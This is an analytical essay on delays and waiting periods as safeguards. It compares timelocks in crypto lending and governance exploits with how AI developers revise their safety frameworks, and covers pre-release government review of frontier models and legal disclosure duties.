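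However, the team was reacting to missing money, which attracts more attention than a pending change. Warning signs had been on the public ledger since 23 March, when someone created four accounts for storing advance approvals, but nobody stopped the attack. BlockSec reports that two of the accounts were linked to council members. The attacker also adapted, obtaining new approvals by 30 March after the council's move on 27 March made the stolen ones useless. Facing a 48-hour delay, someone that patient could have submitted the change just before the Easter weekend, which began two days after the attack.

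Where the delay sits also matters. A delay on the council's decisions would have held up the handover, but the new administrator was an address that the attacker alone controlled. After the handover, the attacker could still have opened a market for the worthless token, given it the highest possible value as collateral and lifted the withdrawal limits without the council's approval. Four Pillars found that the attacker did all of this in a single transaction. A delay in the exchange's own program would have applied to any administrator, including the attacker. Four Pillars recommends at least 48 hours for core changes such as replacing the administrator or opening a market.

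A delay of a day or more would probably have prevented most of the loss if someone had been watching the queue. Handing control of an exchange to an unknown address is unusual and fairly easy to recognise, unlike a subtle change to a risk setting. The three council members who had not signed could have objected, provided the rules let them cancel the transfer, and depositors could have started to leave. If nobody had been watching, the theft would have happened a day or two later. Drift has since made timelocks a condition of reopening and plans to pair them with real-time alerts.

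### Two waits that attackers got around

Beanstalk, a stablecoin project on Ethereum, had a waiting period and still lost about $182 million. Its token holders normally had about seven days to vote on a proposal. To allow urgent repairs, an emergency rule let a two-thirds majority pass a proposal after one day. On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal that would hand over the project's assets. The next day, the attacker borrowed enough to control more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal and repaid the loan, all in one transaction. The attacker kept about $76 million.

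Beanstalk failed the condition that no other route exist, because its emergency route could carry any proposal. The seven-day vote therefore offered no protection from someone who could reach the emergency threshold. The actual delay was one day, and nobody blocked the proposal in that time. A wait between the vote and its execution would have helped more than a longer vote, because the attacker had to repay the flash loan within the same transaction and did so with assets the proposal had just released.

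The attacker who took over Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, waited out the full governance process. In May 2023, token holders approved a proposal that the attacker said used the same logic as an earlier one. After the vote, the attacker replaced the proposal's code. When the new code ran on 20 May, it gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 genuine ones. The attacker took about 483,000 of the project's TORN tokens, worth roughly $2 million, and then proposed to give back control, which happened within a week.

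The voting contract had recorded only the address where the approved code was stored, and the proposer was able to put different code at that address. Anyone who reread the approved code during the two-day wait after the vote was therefore studying code that would never run. The vote had not fixed the code in place, which is easy to overlook because the recorded proposal never changed.

Storing the complete instruction, as Morpho's timelock does, doesn't rule this out, because the instruction can call a second contract whose code somebody may be able to replace. Ishmaev and colleagues describe a common arrangement, called a proxy, in which users keep calling one address while the operators change the code behind it. A stricter timelock could record a hash of all the code involved when the wait begins, and run the instruction only if the code still matches.

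### A repair that had to wait

In 2021, Compound's delay worked as its designers intended, but it made an accident more expensive. At the end of September, Proposal 62 changed how the protocol distributes COMP tokens to its users, and an error in the new code let some of them claim far more than they had earned.

Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, told users that nobody could switch off the payments. Any repair would have to go through Compound's full seven-day process. He estimated that at most 280,000 COMP, then worth more than $80 million, could leak out. On 3 October, someone used a function open to anyone to send about 200,000 more COMP, worth over $60 million, into the faulty contract. The repair took effect around 9 October. Until then, Leshner could do little except ask people to return the tokens, and some did.

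The faulty change had also gone through the seven-day process. Its code was public throughout, but the people who looked at it missed the error. The same process then delayed the correction.

This case illustrates the last condition, that someone be able to act in time. Compound's token holders had the authority to fix the problem, but only through a proposal, which took a week. A guardian could pause some activities, such as new borrowing, but not COMP payments. A faster route for all proposals would have been risky, as the Beanstalk case showed six months later. Compound needed a switch that could stop the payments and do nothing else. Some people would have received their rewards late, but that would have done much less harm than the leak of tokens did.

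### When the delay outlasts the danger

A fast-moving market can cause the same difficulty without any bug. Zbandut and Goldstein set it out formally in their Proposition 4. Write Θ for a vault's risk settings, such as which collateral it accepts and how much it may lend, and δ for the timelock. A change submitted at time t takes effect at t + δ. Until then, the old settings stay in force:

Θ(t + s) = Θ(t) for every s from 0 up to, but not including, δ

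The paper then defines the critical response window, Δ*, as the longest a change to the vault's settings can take and still protect it from an approaching loss. Δ* depends on how volatile the collateral is, how close borrowers are to the point where the vault can sell their collateral, and how much of it buyers would absorb without a large fall in price. If δ is at least as long as Δ*, governance cannot help, because the new settings take effect after the loss.

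Suppose a token that backs a vault's loans is losing 2% of its starting price every hour, and it can fall 12% before the collateral stops covering the loans. The critical response window is then six hours. If the curator submits a change as soon as the fall begins, it takes effect 18 hours too late with a 24-hour timelock and 66 hours too late with a 72-hour timelock. Even a four-hour timelock leaves the curator only two hours to notice the fall, decide what to do and submit the change. The proposition counts only the time after the change is submitted, so real curators have less time than it suggests.

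Zbandut and Goldstein think this mismatch may be common. They write that the response window may be only hours when collateral is volatile, while common on-chain timelocks are often 24 to 72 hours. They recommend that anyone stress-testing a vault assume its settings stay frozen for the length of the timelock.

The proposition is derived almost directly from the definitions. Zbandut and Goldstein do not estimate Δ* for any vault, leaving that to "empirical calibration", which would need data on each vault's collateral and borrowers. So it remains unclear how often a timelock has made a loss worse in this way. The answer could differ greatly between a vault that lends against a major cryptocurrency and one that lends against a thinly traded token. The result also covers only settings subject to the delay and assumes that no helpful change was already queued.

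Put next to the exit window, the proposition reveals a conflict. If users need E days to leave and should have W days to notice and decide, the delay has to satisfy

D ≥ E + W

To let governance respond to a crisis, it also has to satisfy

D < Δ*

Allowing three days to decide and two days to leave, D would have to be at least five days, but a six-hour response window would require it to be less than six hours, so no single delay can meet both requirements. A compromise of two days would leave no exit window and still be far too slow for the crisis.

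### Tightening at once and loosening slowly

Zbandut and Goldstein propose that vaults stop applying the same delay to changes that tighten risk limits and changes that loosen them. A vault would keep its long timelock but add emergency powers, agreed in advance, that can only tighten the limits. Whoever holds those powers could immediately reduce what the vault lends against a falling token, but would have to wait out the full delay to restore the old limit. Morpho's sentinels already work much like this.

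The asymmetry also limits the damage from a stolen key, whereas Beanstalk's emergency power let an attacker take everything. The rule would also have made the Drift attack harder. Accepting a new token as collateral and raising the withdrawal limits both loosen the exchange's protections, so a program that enforced the rule would have delayed them no matter who the administrator was. The rule would not have helped Tornado Cash, where the executed code differed from the approved code.

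Being too cautious usually costs a vault little. Suppose a sentinel pulls $10 million out of a market that earns 8% a year, the alarm turns out to be false, and the curator needs seven days to restore the limit. The vault loses about $15,000 in interest. If the alarm had been real and the market had lost 1%, the sentinel would have saved $100,000. With these invented figures, acting makes sense whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 13%. Without the power to tighten limits quickly, depositors would be protected only from problems that take longer to develop than the timelock lasts.

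Tightening can stop a vault from making new loans, but it can't call back money that borrowers already have. If borrowers have taken everything in a market, the sentinel has nothing to withdraw. Tightening therefore works best early in a crisis, and it only partly solves the problem in Proposition 4.

It can also be hard to say which direction counts as tighter. Demanding more collateral for existing loans after a price fall looks cautious to a lender, but it may leave many borrowers below the new requirement at once and force the sale of their collateral. Zbandut and Goldstein show elsewhere in the paper that lenders recover less per loan when many such sales happen together, because they drive down the price. An emergency power to raise collateral requirements overnight might therefore cause the losses it was meant to prevent. Lowering the limit on new lending does not have this effect,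 so it is safer to allow without notice.

Pausing withdrawals is the most awkward case. A pause can stop a thief from taking what is left, and Drift used one on 1 April. It also traps honest depositors. If a guardian can stop withdrawals for P days while a harmful change is pending, the exit window shrinks to

D − E − P

If a change takes effect after seven days and leaving takes two, depositors have five days to start leaving, and a five-day pause can use up all of that time. A guardian working with a dishonest curator could therefore use a power meant to protect depositors to keep them from leaving before the change takes effect. One way to prevent this is to stop the countdown on every pending change during the pause.

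## How AI developers announce changes to their safety promises

An AI developer's safety framework is its closest equivalent to a vault's published limits. It sets out when a model is too dangerous to train or release and what the developer will then do. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. No contract code enforces these documents. Each developer writes its own framework, decides how it applies to each model and can rewrite it.

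### If-then commitments

Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments that required stricter safeguards once a model passed a certain level of ability.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, requires at least one outside organisation to review Anthropic's full risk report if two conditions are met. The first is that Anthropic concludes its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or that automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. The second is that the public copy of the report leaves out information an outside safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic sends the full report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The policy does not require Anthropic to hold the model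 back in the meantime.

Anthropic judges for itself whether a model meets these conditions, and it has revised the first one more than once. Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. This could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified overall progress in version 3.1. Version 3.4 clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

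Some safety promises are worded so loosely that a developer hardly needs to rewrite them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. A delay on amendments would do little to constrain a developer in these cases, because it can take the step or not without amending anything.

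### What the changelogs leave out

When a developer rewrites its framework, it usually publishes a changelog or a blog post. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much a reader could learn from these accounts alone. Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve frameworks, along with nine companion documents and every account the developers had given of their revisions. Seven developers had published more than one labelled version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. For 12 of these pairs, Zhu traced each commitment from one version to the next.

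Zhu coded 710 commitments, defined as statements that bind the developer to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger or strength, who has to act, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Rewording alone did not count.

Zhu then sorted the material changes by how well the developer's account identified them:

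- Announced: Meta's framework had said that it would not release a high-risk model. The new version allows release with enough safeguards, and the changelog states the change plainly.
- Partially announced: Microsoft doubled the maximum time between discussions of how to improve its framework, from six months to twelve. The changelog mentions only "Adjusting the update cadence".
- Silent: OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the changelog's twelve items mentions it.

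Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes. The developers announced 140 of these changes, partially announced 134 and made 118 silently. The unannounced share is 64% on the strict measure, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, and 30% on the lenient measure, which counts only silent ones.

These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Those revisions contained another 88 material changes, and counting them as unannounced would raise the two rates to about 71% and 43%.

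Across all 12 pairs, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a document or section with less force. Zhu counts a change that goes both ways as a weakening, but the share is still 70% without those cases. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were about as likely to leave out a strengthening entirely as a weakening, but they described weakenings more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since changelog writers may simply be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

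Longer explanations left nearly as many changes unannounced as shorter ones. Explanations that listed more separate items tended to leave out fewer changes, but eight pairs are too few to establish the pattern.

The study's only human coder was its author, Zhu. A Claude model did the first round of coding with Zhu, and other runs of Claude models checked it. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disagreements, so the checks show mainly that different models apply those rules in similar ways. Anthropic, which makes Claude, made 165 of the 392 changes, which is another reason to want a second human coder.

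The coders agreed closely on which changes were material but much less on whether a change was announced or only partially announced. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore more reliable, but it drops to 49% if a whole section of a document counts as announced whenever the account identifies one change in it. Zhu has no comparable figure for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

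### Redlines and replaced files

A redline is a copy of a document that marks every edit since the last version. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions. Zhu tested the redline for the change from version 3.0 to 3.1. It marked all five material changes, while the changelog and version history alone would have left two of them unannounced on the strict measure. Readers still have to work out which edits matter, and sometimes whether an edit strengthens or weakens the promise.

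Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, the revision where one would have been most useful. Zhu found 86 material changes in that revision, 58 of them unannounced by the strict measure. One of the unannounced changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Some documents changed without getting a new version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced at the same web address or under the same label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as the spelling of a contributor's surname. Two were material, both in a file that Meta replaced in March 2025. One narrowed the whole framework so that it no longer covered models that only match the most advanced existing ones. Copies of version 1.1 downloaded before and after the replacement would contain different promises. Comparing their hashes would reveal that the file had changed,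 but only if somebody had kept the earlier file or its hash.

### Legal duties that begin after the change

Two jurisdictions now regulate how developers revise their frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Zhu reports that a large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to review their frameworks at least every twelve months, record how and why they changed them, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

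A timelock delays a change until after it is announced, whereas both of these deadlines start only once the developer has made the change. Under SB 53, new rules can therefore apply for up to 30 days before the public can read them. The EU deadline is shorter, but it is for informing a regulator, not the public. A developer may publish earlier under either regime, but neither requires it to announce a change before the change takes effect.

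Notice given after a change may still serve the purpose of these rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and says the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A regulator gathering evidence can use a document that arrives a month after a change, but anyone who wants to object before the change applies needs earlier notice.

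SB 53 also gives the promises some legal force. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that expects to break a promise now has a reason to change it first, which makes the timing of amendments more important. The 30-day rule would not by itself stop a developer from loosening a promise and relying on the looser version the same day.

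Zhu wants developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Under the existing duties, developers mainly have to give reasons for a revision, which they can do without saying exactly what changed. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the new duty, although in the study's own test the redline did not show whether two of the changes strengthened or weakened the commitment. A complete list would make revisions much easier to check, but it would not give outsiders more time.

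### Anthropic's policy since 2023

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause the development of more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind. It arranged those measures in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter requirements for more dangerous models. Anthropic also said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It expected to loosen these commitments substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

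Version 2.0, from October 2024, added alternatives to pausing. If Anthropic could not immediately meet the ASL-3 standard, its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve quicker measures that offered the same level of assurance. Zhu classes this as a silent weakening of the pause commitment. According to the changelog, the update maintained Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, also describes the original elements as continuing through version 2.2. Both readings have some support in the text, since version 2.2 still required a pause in training when ASL-3 security was missing but no longer contained the general promise of 2023.

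Anthropic's position on competitors had also changed. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company says it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made this concern about competitors central. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay development or release as needed if it has either clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Many of its other safety plans became public goals, and the company grades its own progress toward them.

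Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite:

- Its danger thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.
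- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it said this would undermine the policy's purpose. It also said in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace.

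Stelling and colleagues had pointed out a problem with that argument the year before. If each developer measures its risk against its competitors' risk, they can all lower their standards together. In its new policy, Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to disclose when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. But a company can disclose a risk and carry on without reducing it.

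Another complaint was that Anthropic had gone back on its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he conceded that it had been easy to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". His reply answers the charge that Anthropic broke a binding rule, but it also means the 2023 pause promise never bound the company as the ropes bound Ulysses. Anthropic could remove the promise with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body.

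The policy's own wording on notice also became weaker:

| Version | In effect from | When Anthropic promises to publish a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Before implementing it |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Before it takes effect |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | On or before the day it takes effect |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | On or before the day it takes effect |

Two of these versions promise publication in advance, but neither sets a minimum period, so an hour's notice would be enough. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes advance publication optional. The company's announcement of that version does not mention the new wording.

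Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 on the day the new policy took effect, so outsiders could only respond afterwards. Anthropic says readers pointed out two places where the language could be clearer, including the ambiguous threshold for AI research. It corrected both 37 days later, in version 3.1. With a comment period of the same length, readers could have pointed out the ambiguity before the policy took effect.

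### The insider exemption of May 2025

The ASL-3 Security Standard sets out how well Anthropic must protect a dangerous model's weights, the files needed to run it. Before 14 May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, version 2.2 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, so the exclusion applied to the people best placed to take the weights. The standard still covered other employees.

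Anthropic called this "a minor revision" and gave its reasons in the changelog. It was mainly concerned that many people would get access to an unguarded model and use it to make weapons. It thought this was more likely through a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that so few employees could steal the weights that they did not significantly affect the risk. An outside expert might have objected that one stolen copy, once posted online, would give everyone an unguarded model.

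Anthropic announced this change unusually well, with both a redline and an explanation. But it activated its ASL-3 safeguards at most 17 days after narrowing the standard. The table compares these dates with those that SB 53, had it been in force, and a 30-day timelock would have allowed.

| Rule | Public can read the change | Change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own practice | 14 May | 14 May |
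| SB 53 | By 13 June | 14 May |
| 30-day timelock | 14 May | 13 June |

The timelock would have kept the wider standard in force when Anthropic activated ASL-3, whichever day in May that was. If Anthropic's security already met that standard, waiting would have caused it very little difficulty. Anthropic may have narrowed the standard only to clarify what it covered, so the change does not prove that its security fell short.

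If its security did fall short, Anthropic would have had to wait until 13 June to release the models that needed ASL-3, approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, or openly breach its own policy. It could have avoided this choice by publishing the change by 1 May, so that the narrower standard was in force by 31 May.

This kind of wait could apply only to loosening, with tightening taking effect at once, as with a vault's sentinel. Anthropic could then have switched on its new protections against misuse immediately while the insider exemption was still pending.

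Outsiders would have had 30 days to challenge the reasoning, but no power to cancel the change. A vault depositor can escape new risks by withdrawing, but a customer who stopped using Claude would still have been exposed to whatever a thief did with a stolen model. The wait could have changed the outcome only if critics or Anthropic's own staff had persuaded the company to reconsider.

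## Waiting periods before an AI model is released

Releasing a model can be harder to undo than changing the promises in a safety framework, because people may already have used the model to break into other people's software by the time anyone objects. In 2026 the US government set up a formal but voluntary framework for getting access to the strongest models before their release. California and the European Union require developers to publish or file documents around the time of a release, but these requirements do not impose a waiting period.

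### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at hacking. Section 3 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gives federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test and a voluntary framework.

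The test measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". This definition would exclude a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, who use their early access to protect critical infrastructure. The order adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

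A vault's timelock sets a minimum wait, but these 30 days are a maximum. A developer that gives the government its model one day before partners get it still does what the order describes. The period also counts back from the release to partners, not to the public. If partners are due to receive a model on 31 March, the government can have it from 1 March, and everyone else might get it on 1 April or in June. The order doesn't specify how long partners have the model before the public does, although this head start may be the most useful part of the arrangement, since it lets a bank or a water company fix its software before attackers have the same tool.

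### How 90 days became 30

A draft of the order set a longer period. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 20 May, reported that developers would share models with the government at least 90 days before public release. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, describes the same draft as allowing up to 90 days of access before the release to partners. Only the version Axios reported would have guaranteed the government a minimum period.

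Some companies asked for a much shorter period of 14 days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, which cites CNN. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* attributes the same figure to The Information and other outlets. A group of Republican politicians wanted stricter rules and asked Trump to require government approval of "potentially dangerous" systems.

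Trump was due to sign on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. The Washington Post also attributed the refusal to calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but Musk denied this and Meta disputed it. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Sacks then secured the 30 days and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

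None of these accounts ties 14, 30 or 90 days to an estimate of how long it takes to test a model. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the shorter window was a minor win for the industry in an order that otherwise barely changed. He said companies still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

The government intervened in two releases before the framework was ready. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited version of the same model. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week. According to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, the company took both models offline to comply and said it disagreed with how the government handled the matter. The Washington Examiner's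 *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards.

While that ban was in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

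The limited preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those defending against attacks. The company said it had agreed to the limited preview because this seemed the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

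The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. According to Fortune (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, during which OpenAI made many changes. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

The order describes a waiting period before trusted partners receive a model, but the public's 13-day wait began when those partners received it. The wait also had no fixed end. On 26 June, businesses waiting for GPT-5.6 knew only that OpenAI hoped to release it "in the coming weeks".

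### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government classified the benchmarks and thresholds but left the framework unclassified and unpublished.

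Officials went through the framework with more than ten companies on 4 August, and sources described some of it to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, a model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and fewer employees may have access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. Testing a near-final version is more informative but leaves less time to fix any problems.

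The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The government may have good reasons for this, since open models help competition and researchers, but it means the waiting period does not apply to the releases that are hardest to undo. A developer can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), while smaller developers complained they could not see the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right asked for the framework in September. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued four federal offices for the records on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Reed (2026), in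 *White House withholds AI testing framework records*, says the White House cyber office responded by withholding all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages.

### Has it become a licence?

In July, a White House official disputed reports that the administration had given OpenAI a green light for GPT-5.6. The official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI said that it had received a green light.

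Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It describes the ban on Anthropic's models as an implicit threat to every other developer, and argues that OpenAI gave way two weeks later in response to that threat. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to an administration with a record of punishing its critics deciding in secret who gets a model and when. For example, it could give one political party early access before an election and refuse the other. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished.

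Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the arrangement a "soft compliance system" in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a security risk, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that the courts would have blocked any attempt.

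The companies disagree about what should replace it. 高 reports that OpenAI wants Congress to set a national standard that overrides state laws. Anthropic goes further and supports mandatory testing, with government power to block dangerous models. Google prefers voluntary audits checked by an independent body under federal oversight. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open models.

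The dispute is largely about what would happen if a company released a model after the government had asked it to wait. The release would be illegal under a licensing law. It is legal under the order, but the Commerce Department could then impose export controls, as it did within days of Fable's wide release. No developer is known to have released a model after such a request. Google's experience fits the official description better, since Fortune (2026) reports only that the company gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release in July.

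On this evidence, the administration is right about the law and Conner about OpenAI's incentives. The GPT-5.6 preview worked much like a licence, but one case and a threat do not show that every later release needs approval. An informal licence is in some respects worse for outsiders than a formal one, which would normally come with published criteria and a decision the company could challenge in court.

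### What the law requires at release

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law imposes no waiting period, so a developer can release the model as soon as the report is ready. After release, the developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

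New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Carnegie Endowment also traces Illinois's framework to SB 53, which suggests that Illinois requires disclosure at release rather than a waiting period beforehand.

The EU's process starts earlier. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a computing threshold, currently 10²⁵ operations in training. This notice can be due well before training ends. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also give the AI Office a detailed report on the model's risks by the time they release it. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days after the release.

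The Code's closest equivalent to a waiting period is its rule that a developer must have its safety framework in place at least two weeks before releasing a covered model. This might delay a new developer, but an established one already has a framework and can release its next model on the day it files the report. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to restrict or withdraw a model, but developers do not need its approval before release.

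None of these laws gives the public time to read about a particular model and object before it becomes available. Lawmakers may have had good reasons not to require a waiting period. A fixed wait would also delay models that are safer than the ones they replace, and a developer in another country might not have to observe it.

### Mergers and drug trials

For decades, American law has used short waiting periods after which an action can proceed by default. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer. If neither agency acts, they can complete the deal.

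An agency with doubts can demand more documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have supplied them. The agency generally has to persuade a court to stop the deal. Unlike the curator of a Morpho version 2 vault, who can keep a clearance indefinitely, the companies need to file again if they don't complete the merger within a year of clearance.

The law also has to stop companies from merging in practice before they formally close the deal. In January 2025, XCL Resources, Verdun Oil and EP Energy agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because XCL and Verdun had taken control of some of EP's business, including its drilling plans, before the waiting period ended. A waiting period for AI models would have the same problem. A developer could give a model to its own staff, then to 20 partners, then to a waiting list of a million people, and say each time that it had not yet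 released the model. The rule would need to define which of these steps counts as a release.

The second example is the start of a drug trial. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its plan and its laboratory and animal results. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives them unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". An ethics committee also has to approve the trial. The FDA can still impose a hold later if the trial turns out to be more dangerous than it seemed.

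Drug-trial rules also treat changes that tighten safeguards differently from changes that loosen them, as a vault's sentinel role does. If participants face an apparent immediate hazard, researchers can change the trial at once to remove it and tell the FDA afterwards.

Both waits resemble a timelock with a guardian, since the plan goes ahead unless someone with the power to object does so. They work without much publicity because the agencies have staff whose job is to read the filings, though everyone else then depends on how well the staff do it. In return, a company knows that it can proceed if the agency doesn't object in time. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have known on the first day when it could release GPT-5.6 if officials raised no objection, and officials would have had to give a definite reason to make it wait longer. The comparison with AI models is weaker on timing, because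 a drug usually stays the same during a month of review, while a developer may improve its model every few days.

### Retiring a model

Model retirement is one deployment change that developers routinely announce in advance. Anthropic promises in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, so that businesses can test a replacement. Fable's users did not get this notice in June 2026, because Anthropic took the model offline the day the government's directive arrived.

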